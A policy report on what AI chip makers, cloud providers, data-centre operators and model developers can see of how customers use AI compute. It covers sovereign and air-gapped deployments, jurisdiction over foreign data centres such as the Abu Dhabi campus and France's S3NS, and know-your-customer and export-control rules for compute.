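# Limits of Provider-Side Monitoring When AI Compute Is Sovereign or Air-Gapped

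## Who the provider is and what each one can see

Provider-side monitoring is the oversight of artificial intelligence by the companies that supply it. A firm that makes AI chips, runs data centres, rents out computing power or develops a model can often watch how customers use its product, and can limit or end the service when they break the rules. Many proposals for regulating AI rely on this oversight. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argued that companies renting out computing power should serve regulators roughly as banks do, by keeping records, verifying who their customers are and turning away those who break the law. This only works if the company can see some of what its customers do, and how much it can see depends heavily on where the AI runs.

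How much Google can see of Gemini's use depends on where the model runs. When a programmer reaches Gemini over the internet through Google's API, Google keeps every prompt, its context and the model's output for 55 days under its *Additional usage policies*. Automated systems scan the traffic for prohibited uses, and authorised employees can read what those systems flag. Google may write to the customer, cap or suspend access or, for serious violations, close the account. A government ministry can also run Gemini inside its own building, on a version of Google's cloud that has no outside connection. Staff carry the software in on a portable drive, and according to Google Cloud's *Sovereign Cloud*, Google can neither reach the system remotely nor shut it down. Google would not see the prompts entered there or know that anyone had sent them.

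The ministry has a copy of the model's *weights* in its building. These are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. *Training* sets the weights by adjusting them as the model runs over large amounts of data. *Inference* is the use of a trained model to answer a query. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run inference without the developer's involvement. A *floating-point operation*, or FLOP, is one calculation on two numbers, typically an addition or a multiplication, and people in the field measure the size of a computing job in FLOP. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, estimated that the largest training runs likely passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

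### Four providers

The word "provider" covers four kinds of company, and they see very different things.

The chip maker designs and sells the processors, and it knows more about who buys them than about who uses them. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, separates its customers into two groups in *Segment Information*, part of the annual report it filed in February 2026. Direct customers include distributors and server manufacturers, and indirect customers, including public-sector bodies, buy through them. Two direct customers accounted for 36% of NVIDIA's revenue in the year the report covers. NVIDIA sorts revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters and warns that the end customer and the shipping address may be somewhere else. Buyers with headquarters in Taiwan accounted for $42.3 billion, and NVIDIA estimates that 76% of the data-centre revenue from these buyers came from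 end customers in the United States and Europe. NVIDIA may well have better records than it publishes, but a seller that has to estimate which region its end customers are in may not know which building the chips are in.

After delivery, NVIDIA offers chip owners a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. The owner installs a small program that streams power draw, temperature, utilisation and errors to NVIDIA's cloud. The program can also request attestation, a signed check that the chip is genuine and its firmware unaltered. NVIDIA states that the program collects only data about the machine and therefore no prompts. Owners can decline the service, and NVIDIA denies that its chips contain tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

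The data-centre operator supplies the building, electricity, cooling and network links. It knows where the racks stand, how much power they draw and how much data goes in and out. These measurements are routine. Heim and colleagues note that European Union rules require operators to report energy use and data traffic for sites with 500 kilowatts or more of installed computing equipment. An operator that only leases out floor space cannot see inside its tenant's machines.

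The cloud provider controls the servers and rents out time on them. Heim and colleagues group it with the data-centre operator as one "compute provider". This fits a company like Amazon that does both jobs, but sovereign arrangements often split them. Drawing on interviews and privacy policies, they found that compute providers already hold the customer's name and payment details, along with data on the hardware ordered, the hours it ran, its power draw and the traffic between machines. Some also record how heavily each chip is used. A customer can fake much of the identity data but would find it very difficult or impossible to alter the billing records. Cloud services are normally designed so that the provider cannot see the customer's code or data.

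A company can still learn something about a particular customer from records of this sort. Smith (2025) reported in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had examined a military customer's account without opening any of its content, and had found evidence of the customer's storage consumption and use of AI services in Microsoft's own business records.

If the model developer also runs the service, every prompt passes through its systems, so it has the most direct view of what people are asking for. Once the weights move to a customer's machines, the developer no longer receives the prompts. Microsoft (2025) made the same point about software in general, saying that it cannot see how customers use its products on their own servers.

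One company can hold several of these roles. Google designs chips, operates data centres, sells cloud services and develops Gemini, so "Google can see it" means little unless the reader knows which role is meant.

### Five questions

Oversight tries to answer five questions about any use of AI, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

"User" often has two meanings, because the customer who signs the contract may serve thousands of people whose names the provider never learns. When a ministry signs, for example, the ministry is the customer and its analysts are the users.

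A cloud provider can easily tell where its own chips are. This is hard for a chip maker, since owners can resell or move the chips they bought.

A provider can calculate the most compute a customer could have used by multiplying the number of chips rented, the speed of each chip, and the length of the rental. If a customer rents 10,000 chips for 100 days, and each can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, together they can perform at most about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Heim and colleagues point out that such a total is an upper bound on any single job, even if the provider knows nothing about the jobs. Real jobs use less because chips never run at full speed throughout.

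The most important distinction between workloads, the jobs run on AI chips, is whether they are training or inference. Heim and colleagues expected a leading-edge 2024 training run to occupy tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of communication between them and little internet traffic. A cloud provider could look for that profile without reading the customer's code, although a customer could disguise it with some loss of performance.

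A provider may not be able to tell what a customer uses a model for from billing and power data. Two customers might run the same model on the same number of chips, one to translate hospital leaflets and the other to translate intercepted phone calls, and their bills and power draw could be identical. To distinguish them, the provider would need to see the content, and sometimes even that would not be enough, since a request to translate a conversation does not include the reason for wanting it. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that compute providers could not verify even which data a customer had trained on without directly seeing its code or data.

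### Sovereign and air-gapped

Two properties of a deployment decide most of what follows, and people often run them together.

*Sovereign compute* is AI hardware that a state, or an operator it has chosen, controls both legally and in daily operation. The hardware may or may not be connected to outside networks.

*Air-gapped* hardware has no physical link to the internet or to the provider's network. The usual glossary definition, which Synac's *air gap* reproduces, adds that data crosses the gap only by hand, under human control, as when someone carries a disk across a room. Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, quotes a colleague's proposal to add "or wirelessly", since a machine with no cables may still have a radio. Manual transfer matters for oversight because updates can go in on a drive, and usage logs could come out on one if the people who run the site agree to send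 them.

Sovereignty and air-gapping can occur separately. In France, S3NS, a subsidiary of the defence and technology group Thales, runs a cloud on Google's technology under local law. This cloud is sovereign but not air-gapped, because it normally has a connection to Google. Its designers intend it to keep working for up to 12 months if the link is cut. Air-gapped systems can also belong to private companies. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped documentation* lists commercial entities among the customers for the disconnected product, and a company's isolated server room is not sovereign in any useful sense. Google can still fully manage an air-gapped installation, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped frequently asked questions*. Since Google cannot reach the system remotely, this presumably requires people on site.

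### Seven ways to run a model

The table below roughly orders the common deployments from the one where the model developer sees the most to the one where it sees nothing. Each cell names the provider that can normally answer the question without special help from the host (whoever controls the machines). "Licensor" means the cloud provider or model developer that sold an *on-premise licence*, a contract to run the model on hardware the customer controls.

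| Deployment | Who is the user? | Where are the chips? | How much compute? | What kind of workload? | What is it for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Model developer, for the account holder | Cloud provider, data-centre operator | Cloud provider, model developer | Cloud provider, model developer | Model developer, from prompts |
| Third-party cloud | Cloud provider, for the account holder | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Cloud provider, model developer, both or neither, depending on model and contract |
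| Service with no retention of prompts | Company running the service | Company running the service | Company running the service | Company running the service | Live automated checks only, where the company runs them |
| Classified cloud run by a contractor | Contractor, for the agency | Contractor | Contractor | Contractor | Contractor's cleared staff, if the agency permits |
| Connected on-premise installation | Licensor, for the licensee | Licensor | Licensor, if the link carries usage data | Licensor, in part, if the link carries usage data | No provider |
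| Air-gapped installation | Licensor, for the licensee | Licensor, as of installation | Upper limit only, from the hardware delivered | No provider | No provider |
| Open-weight model on the user's own hardware | Chip maker, for the first buyer | Chip maker, at best as of shipping | Upper limit only, if the chip maker knows the purchase | No provider | No provider |

The purpose column gives out first. What lasts longest is knowledge from the day of the sale, which goes stale.

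On a third-party cloud, who can see the prompts depends on the contract, and terms differ even for a single model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is available through both Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google. According to AWS's *Data retention*, customers must normally let AWS keep prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and review them, and Anthropic receives none of this data. On Google Cloud, customers must agree to share the data with Anthropic. An investigator looking into misuse of Fable 5 would therefore need to know which cloud the user had rented to know which company to ask. By default, Google also exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement, presumably the larger ones, from prompt logging for most of its own models.

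A provider can still monitor a service that retains no prompts or outputs. AWS offers a setting that keeps both out of durable storage and blocks requests to any model whose developer requires retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that the company requires retention for its most capable models because some misuse shows up only across many requests. Anthropic has temporarily exempted eligible business customers, but automated classifiers still check their traffic as it passes. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that OpenAI has announced a system that also monitors for safety without keeping prompts. Without retention, however, a reviewer cannot search last month's requests for a pattern. Anthropic is also introducing an arrangement that keeps the monitoring records in cloud infrastructure the customer controls.

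A contractor that runs a classified cloud may have all the data an ordinary cloud provider has, including usage metering and access logs, but secrecy law limits whom it can tell. The model developer knows about as much as the agency chooses to pass on, unless the developer's own staff hold clearances and the agency lets them see the data.

The link between a connected on-premise installation and the provider can carry updates and reports on the health of the machines without carrying the customer's prompts. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* describes Gemini running on a Google-certified hardware configuration on the customer's premises, with all the customer's data staying in the local network. Businesses as well as governments use such installations. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* names the Japanese telecoms company KDDI among the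 early adopters of on-premise Gemini, alongside several Singapore government bodies.

Cutting the link also stops updates and health reports. Before an air-gapped installation, Google surveys the site for space, power and cooling, and a hardware company ships the racks, so the suppliers initially know the address and the number of chips. After that, they learn only what the host tells them or, if the host has hired them to run the system, what their staff see.

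An *open-weight model*, such as Google's Gemma or OpenAI's gpt-oss, is one whose weights anyone can download and run. The developer has no customer to check and no service to switch off. An open-weight model can run in any of the other deployments. On a rented cloud, the cloud provider still has its billing and hardware data, though it may take less interest in the content. For example, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon keeps flagged traffic to OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days but exempts the gpt-oss models. On hardware the user owns, there is no cloud provider, and the remaining outside records are the chip maker's sales ledger, which may name only a distributor, and the power and traffic readings of any data-centre operator.

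## Sovereign compute: who operates it and whose law reaches it

Governments often call a data centre sovereign because it stands on their soil. Their clearest legal claim to it comes from its location, which lets police enter the building, courts order the staff to produce records, and regulators close the site. International lawyers call this the territorial principle. They also recognise a nationality principle, under which a state may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. If a US company runs a data centre in Warsaw, Poland can regulate the site and the United States can regulate the company. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes such an operator as a "jurisdictional hook" for its home government.

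In 2013 US investigators obtained a warrant for a customer's emails that Microsoft kept on a server in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, arguing that a US warrant had no force in Ireland, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress responded in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires US service providers to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" wherever they store it. China puts a similar duty on its own companies, as Richardson and colleagues point out. Under the wording of the US act, a company that never holds a sovereign customer's data has nothing to produce.

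Governments could use the same authority to regulate AI. Under the nationality principle, the United States could require Amazon's data centres in Frankfurt as well as Virginia to meet the bank-like duties that Heim and colleagues proposed. US law may also cover the chips in a data centre where no US company operates. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), the United States claims authority over some goods that foreign companies make entirely abroad with US technology, and its export controls can apply to a chip throughout its life, including its use, storage and disposal.

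### 775 projects outside the United States

Richardson and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the world's computing capacity is run by foreign operators. In the second and third quarters of 2024, they used one question per country to ask Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any sovereign compute projects, such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. Where the answer was unclear, they searched Google and industry databases. They recorded 26 variables per project and reviewed every entry by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion in total. Few projects publish how many chips they have, so the researchers used investment value as a stand-in for compute capacity.

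| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Company from the host country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | Negligible | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

US companies run fewer than one project in five but account for almost half of the investment, so their projects must be much larger than average. In 26 countries, all the investment with a known US or Chinese operator is in projects run by US companies. In eight countries, mostly in Africa and South Asia, it is all in projects run by Chinese companies. The study combines its result with Synergy Research Group's estimate that 54% of the world's capacity is inside the United States. Adding 48% of the remaining 46% gives 0.54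 + (0.46 × 0.48), or about 76% of global capacity on which the US government might have some legal hold. For AI data centres the figure is 80%.

These numbers are uncertain. The researchers could not name an operator for 53% of projects, partly because many planned sites had not announced one. The US share of investment would stay at 48% if US companies ran none of the unassigned investment and would rise to 84% if they ran all of it. China publishes little about its data centres, which probably inflates the US share. A separate figure, the share of investment value operated by foreign companies, is also 53%. It is the sum of the US and Chinese shares, and it slightly overstates foreign control because the Chinese share includes data centres inside China.

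The definition of "operator" is a harder problem for oversight. Richardson and colleagues counted a company as an operator if it either ran the site or provided cloud services there. Their default list includes both Amazon, which owns and manages its servers, and Equinix, which mainly leases space and power to tenants who bring their own. Both companies are subject to US law, but Equinix generally cannot see inside its tenants' machines. The 48% is therefore an estimate of how much capacity has an operator that the US government can give orders to, and the share whose operator could report on workloads must be smaller.

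The data also stop in 2024, before the largest sovereign deals. The first phase of a campus in Abu Dhabi will cost $30 billion for one gigawatt, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). That is about a twelfth of the dataset's total. At the same price per gigawatt, the full five-gigawatt plan would cost $150 billion. Whether the campus counts as American or Emirati could noticeably change the overall result.

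### American operators in Abu Dhabi

The US and UAE governments announced the campus in May 2025. Under the terms in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by the country's national security adviser, would build the campus, and several US companies would help operate it. The campus would serve the largest US cloud companies and other approved cloud providers. The two governments would cooperate on identity checks for anyone seeking access, and the UAE would prevent diversion of the technology. The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres, according to The Straits Times.

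The US Commerce Department set the security conditions through export licences granted to particular companies. Microsoft said that licences approved in September 2025 let it ship more than 60,000 NVIDIA chips to the UAE under "stringent" safeguards (Associated Press, *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE*, Fortune, 2025). The first approvals reportedly went to companies other than G42, which had to wait, and a G42 spokesperson then told Semafor that the company could safely own such chips (*G42 leans on security in US chip talks*). An early approval for the UAE and Saudi Arabia covered 35,000 chips, far fewer than the roughly 500,000 needed for one gigawatt (Middle East Institute, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia*, 2026), but it set up a legal route for much larger sales.

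The United States then dropped its licence requirement for the most important buyers. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a July 2026 rule in the Federal Register, lets UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, receive advanced AI chips without a licence. The rule also exempts G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight US companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Everyone else in the country, including state-owned corporations and government contractors, still needs a licence, and bans on certain military uses remain in force. The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027, and by then they must become US companies or apply again.

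Removing the licences also removed the conditions attached to them. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, point out that limits on remote access from China had existed only as licence terms, and conclude that the US government now has less visibility and less legal authority in the Gulf. In November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restored some control by announcing an interim rule meant to stop customers from getting round chip restrictions by renting time in a third country's data centres (BIS, *News and Updates*). Operators can comply with such a rule only if they know who their customers are.

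Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become a mostly US-owned company. Leber and colleagues expect this would give Washington more oversight of it. US ownership would strengthen the US claim to jurisdiction under the nationality principle, and a study like Richardson's would count G42's sites as American. It would not necessarily change who controls physical access to the servers.

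What a US company can see in Abu Dhabi depends on who owns and runs the machines. If Microsoft or Oracle runs its own cloud on the campus, it has the same customer and usage records as it would anywhere else. If G42 or a ministry owns and runs the servers, the US company knows only what it sold and what the owner chooses to tell it. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, found that the campus will probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials are considering putting facilities that hold the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. G42 says work is going ahead as planned. If the sites do split up, American staff might work at some of them but never enter the military ones.

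### Google's cloud, run by Thales

The S3NS arrangement in France separates the company that makes the technology, Google, from the one that runs it, a Thales subsidiary. The service, PREMI3NS, holds the SecNumCloud 3.2 qualification from ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency. That standard caps the share of a cloud operator that non-EU companies may own, because France wants an operator that no foreign government can claim as its own under the nationality principle. Google Cloud says that it and Thales are extending the model to Germany.

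S3NS has the customer accounts, the billing records and the machines. Google presumably learns which software versions are running and what faults need fixing, since it has to supply the updates. Google's public description doesn't list what the connection carries. A US court could order Google to hand over whatever it receives through that connection, but the order would not bind S3NS, which is a French company.

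Washington could still forbid Google to supply updates. The cloud is promised to keep running for up to 12 months without Google, which is roughly how long S3NS would have to find a replacement. The system would become riskier to run during that time because it would receive no new security patches from Google. The ban would take effect slowly, and imposing it would be a very public act against an ally.

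Google also offers European customers a lighter arrangement on its public cloud, which it continues to operate. Customers can keep their encryption keys on outside systems, restrict which support staff may work on their account by country and security clearance, and use chips that isolate data in memory during processing. With these controls, the US company still runs the servers and sees the usage but can't read the content.

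### An installation Google cannot reach

Google's air-gapped product, Google Distributed Cloud, goes furthest in isolation. Customers can use it to run Gemini, the open-weight Gemma models, document search, translation and speech recognition. The US military has accredited the system at Impact Level 6, which covers classified information up to Secret, and Google says it is also allowed to host Top Secret work. The US government is therefore among the buyers that want this degree of isolation.

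Google says it cannot reach the system or shut it down, and a buyer can check much of this claim. Engineers can confirm that no cable or radio link leaves the site. Inspecting all the software that arrives on a drive is harder, but without a link, hidden code would have no easy way to send anything out.

The nationality principle still applies to Google after installation, but it has little practical effect. Google never receives the prompts, so a court cannot obtain them from Google. The government could order Google to stop delivering updates or new models, but the models already installed would keep working.

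Google markets these products with the warning that an AI system is "only as sovereign as the layer you cannot control or replace". For nearly every buyer, that layer is the chip. Richardson and colleagues found US-designed graphics processors in every AI project for which they had information, and US companies had some role, often as suppliers, in projects worth 93% of the AI investment in their dataset. A ministry that has excluded its American cloud provider will probably need American chips again in a few years. This gives the US government influence over the ministry's next purchase but does not let it see how the ministry uses the chips it already has.

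### Does a US operator mean US oversight?

Much of the hope that companies can police sovereign compute rests on the assumptions that a US company operates the site, that US law binds that company abroad, and that the company can see what its customers are doing and is free to report it. On this reasoning, the US government will know what those customers are doing and can act on it.

Even the operator's identity is often unclear. The Abu Dhabi campus is to have an Emirati builder and several American partners, and the public terms do not specify who will control which racks. In France, Google is the better-known name, but Thales's subsidiary runs the service. A government that wanted to send an order to the operator would first have to identify it, and for more than half of the projects in the 2024 dataset it could not have done so from public records.

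The legal premise holds up best, but the nationality principle only permits the US to regulate its companies abroad. Someone still has to write a duty to keep records or report customers, and in the Gulf those duties were in licences that the US government then stopped requiring. The host country also has its own legal claim, and its police can reach the building. Richardson and colleagues say that whether a legal claim turns into control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements, and they expect governments to have to negotiate. If Washington ordered an operator to report and the host government ordered it to stay silent, the operator would have to break one country's law. Morgan Lewis warns of the same conflict in contracts, since Chinese customers may be unable to sign a clause accepting that US export controls apply to them.

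The case for provider-side monitoring depends mostly on what the operator can see, and this is its weakest point. A US cloud provider in the Gulf could probably tell that a state research institute was training a large model, but not whether the model was learning Arabic dialects or missile aerodynamics. If the institute held its own encryption keys, the provider could not find out by inspecting the workload. Legal authority over the provider would not help, because the provider would not have the information.

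A contract can bar a cloud provider from examining workloads it is technically able to examine, or require it to delete prompts as soon as it has answered them. A US court could override the contract and demand the records, but it would get only what the provider had kept. An order covering future workloads would be more useful, since the provider could start logging. But logging would break the terms that attracted the customer, who might leave after finding out.

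Finally, the government has to want the information. Leber and colleagues argue that the US gave up its conditions in the UAE and got little visible in return. In the July rule, the administration argues that the UAE has a working export control system of its own and that a BIS export control officer posted there works closely with local authorities. That officer may well learn things about smuggled chips that no cloud provider could. But the arrangement depends on Emirati cooperation and is aimed at the movement of goods, so it would not reveal what a ministry was training.

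The US government can instruct a US operator to refuse a customer, keep a certain record or end a service. This power is strongest where an American company owns and manages the servers. It weakens as control passes to the host, until Washington can only threaten to withhold updates and future sales.

### Why buyers want their suppliers blind

Many buyers are trying to escape that power to instruct. A French hospital or an Emirati ministry has no say in US law, but the CLOUD Act may require a US company to hand over the buyer's files even if French or Emirati law forbids it. A company's promise to resist would not settle the matter, because Microsoft did resist in the Dublin case and Congress changed the law. The buyer is safer if the supplier holds no data, or only encrypted data that it cannot read.

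Fear of a remote shut-off is also grounded in real events. In 2025, after the review described earlier, Microsoft switched off some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. People who want companies to police their customers can fairly count this as a success, but any other defence ministry could see it as a reason never to depend on a service that a foreign company can switch off. American officials seem to share this concern, judging from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the company's limits on the use of its models.

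Access to chips has been just as unsteady. The US tightened its export rules in late 2023 and effectively stopped NVIDIA's best chips from reaching Saudi Arabia and the UAE. *Trump's AI thaw*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, describes flagship projects that stalled and Chinese suppliers who stepped in with few or no limits on use. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that Emirati officials accepted the security reasons for the controls but resented how the US applied them. By July 2026 the same officials had chips without a licence. Morgan Lewis noted in February that the Biden administration's global system for rationing chips was still on the books, though the Trump administration does not enforce it, so a later government could revive it. Data centres take years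 to build and pay for, so buyers struggle to plan around rules that change this fast.

An American operator can make a site a target. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces published a video that named the Abu Dhabi project as a possible target and showed its location on a map.

Keeping the supplier out has drawbacks for the buyer. Richardson and colleagues found that US companies run a disproportionate share of the largest and most AI-focused sites, so a country that insists on a local operator may get a smaller site or wait longer for it. About 12% of the projects in their dataset had run into serious setbacks such as delays, cancellations or trouble finding customers.

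The case for preventing a supplier from monitoring how its system is used is strongest when the danger is a foreign government reading a hospital's records, and much weaker when the danger is the host government itself. If a security service used an air-gapped model to identify dissidents, the secrecy that protected the country from the US government would also hide the service's actions from outsiders. A national regulator, court or parliament could still investigate if it had legal access and was willing to use it. Countries differ enormously in both respects, and the supplier cannot make up for a missing regulator.

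A host can also choose to share some information about its compute with outsiders. G42 has proposed a "Common Operating Picture" that would give a continuous, verifiable view of where its US-made chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the approach could be "unprecedented". G42 could report on location and control without revealing any prompts, so it would disclose much less than it would under foreign monitoring of content. But G42 would be reporting on itself, so outsiders would need some way to check the reports. The July rule let G42 obtain the chips without requiring it to adopt the system.

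## Know-your-customer checks

A company that sells or rents computing power can at least ask who is buying. The model for this is the *know-your-customer* (KYC) rules in banking. Under the US Bank Secrecy Act and the later PATRIOT Act, a bank must verify a new customer's identity and find out who ultimately owns or controls a corporate customer (its *beneficial owners*). It must also scrutinize risky customers more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the government.

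Regulators did not enforce the banks' reporting duty between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, customers broke large sums into smaller ones, and Congress eventually made that a crime. Egan and Heim (2023) present this history as a warning in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* and then adapt the banks' duties to AI.

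### The 2023 proposal

Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a cloud provider would check any customer renting enough compute to train a frontier model. They suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount used to train the leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which would have covered only a handful of projects. The threshold is a total in FLOP, which the provider can work out from the chip-hours on the customer's bill. The government would revise the threshold as training became more efficient.

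A provider may not know in advance how much compute a customer will use. Egan and Heim say that orders large enough to require a check normally go through a sales team, because thousands of connected chips are scarce and cost tens of millions of dollars to rent. For the remaining cases, they propose warning the customer at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cutting off access at 100% if the customer has not passed the check. They expect few customers to be near the threshold, since most need either far less compute or far more.

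The provider would record the customer's legal name, proof of incorporation, directors and senior managers. It would also record the name, date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number of each beneficial owner, meaning anyone who holds at least 25% of the company or exercises substantial control over it. The provider would check these details against government registries, ask in general terms what the compute is for, and look into anyone the customer sublets it to. It would then monitor usage at a high level so that it could question a customer who had promised only to run a model but seemed to be training one.

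The provider would keep most of these records and report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile to the government. The profile might include being on a sanctions list or the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled US goods. It might also include strong ties to a country of concern, unclear funding, or a request for much more compute than the best current models need. Officials could then order the provider to pause or end the service.

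Egan and Heim designed their know-your-customer scheme for rented compute. They preferred renting to selling because a cloud provider can suspend a customer at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip or control what its owner does with it. When a government buys its own machines instead of renting them, the provider can no longer suspend its access.

### What US law requires in December 2026

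No US law imposes the whole scheme. A 2021 executive order directed the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies verify and record the identity of people opening accounts, as a defence against hackers. The department proposed a rule to do this in January 2024 but seems never to have finalised it. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), which suggests that providers have no general duty to report it now.

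Existing duties come mostly from export controls and concern foreign buyers. In May 2025 BIS gave chip sellers a list of warning signs, which Morgan Lewis sets out. A seller should be suspicious if it cannot learn where the chips will be installed or where the buyer's parent company is headquartered, or if the data centre cannot show it has the power and cooling to run them. Another warning sign is a cloud company that will not confirm that its users are based outside China. BIS also asked for extra scrutiny of data centres that can run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips.

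A seller who sees a warning sign must investigate before shipping. Export law treats a company as "knowing" about a violation if it was aware of a high probability of one, and in July 2025 an exporter paid $140 million in a settlement that rested on this definition. A signed promise from the customer does not protect a seller who had other reasons for doubt. Sellers also may not "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff to discourage customers from saying what the chips are for. This rule covers information about the sale and does not appear to require a supplier to stay connected to the machines afterwards, so a supplier can lawfully deliver a system it will be unable to monitor.

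BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a seller needs a licence to send advanced chips to any firm whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever the firm itself is located. For some less advanced chips that China may buy case by case, a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires the recipient in China to run "rigorous" KYC procedures of its own to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

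The largest change came on 19 November 2026, when BIS's interim rule on remote access took effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip speed. NVIDIA's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

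The new rule bases its threshold on the computing capacity available to a customer, rather than on the computation the customer has performed, as Egan and Heim's threshold does. Running at top speed, 760 H100s would need about four years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, the scale of the largest training runs in 2025. The rule therefore covers much smaller customers than Egan and Heim had in mind. The rule, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), requires data-centre operators to perform "robust due diligence" on customers, including their direct and indirect owners. An operator already serving such customers above the rule's threshold has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

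The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion. Buyers with a US headquarters or parent are exempt, though the exporter must report those sales. A Brazilian ministry buying its own chips will therefore need a US licence, while a US cloud company building a data centre in Brazil will not.

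The rule also repealed most of the Biden administration's chip-rationing system, the AI Diffusion Rule (BIS, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025), so a later government would have to write a new rule to revive it. The repeal removed several licence exceptions and the control on exporting certain closed model weights. BIS kept an exception for chip manufacturing and its claim of authority over advanced chips made anywhere in the world with US technology.

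Another route to chips is the "validated end user" scheme, in which BIS approves a data-centre operator in advance so that its suppliers need no licence for each shipment. CustomsMobile, a site that reprints US trade regulations, showed the conditions in force in August 2026. The operator needed a good record, or a credible plan, on security, compliance with export law and human rights. The operator, its parent companies, its subsidiaries and its staff could have no ties to military or military-intelligence users as US rules define them. Approved operators also had to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. The AI Diffusion Rule had rewritten parts of this scheme, so the rule's repeal may have changed some of these conditions.

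Congress has not settled whether BIS may regulate remote access directly. The 2018 export control law does not explicitly mention it, according to *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator McCormick's office. The November rule works around this by regulating chip sales, with checks on who will use the chips. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled US technology over a network. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, and the Senate sent it to its banking committee, according to The Lobby's bill tracker page, *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill had not become law when BIS issued the November rule, and it will lapse if the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

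### Screening before the sale

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) tried to rate the methods that the US could put in place within about a year. Their "enhanced" KYC check would apply to buyers that BIS considers high-risk. The seller would collect ownership and shareholding records, the names of top executives, the facility's address and the intended use, and screen this information against five US government lists. Commercial software would search company filings for hidden links to restricted organisations. The seller would then submit a signed statement to BIS that it had found no warning signs or had resolved any it found.

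They rate this method "medium", meaning it gives real assurance but a sophisticated buyer can get around it. The software depends on the quality of its data and may miss a buyer with a complex enough corporate structure. They also say that the method screens purchasers before export and cannot provide ongoing monitoring.

An audit of the seller's KYC work also gets "medium". An accredited outsider would confirm that the seller had done its checks and had not avoided awkward facts. The audit depends on sellers reporting which customers have crossed the threshold, and a seller who wants to avoid scrutiny can leave one out. BIS could catch some omissions by comparing the reports with licences and shipping records. No accreditation system for such auditors exists yet.

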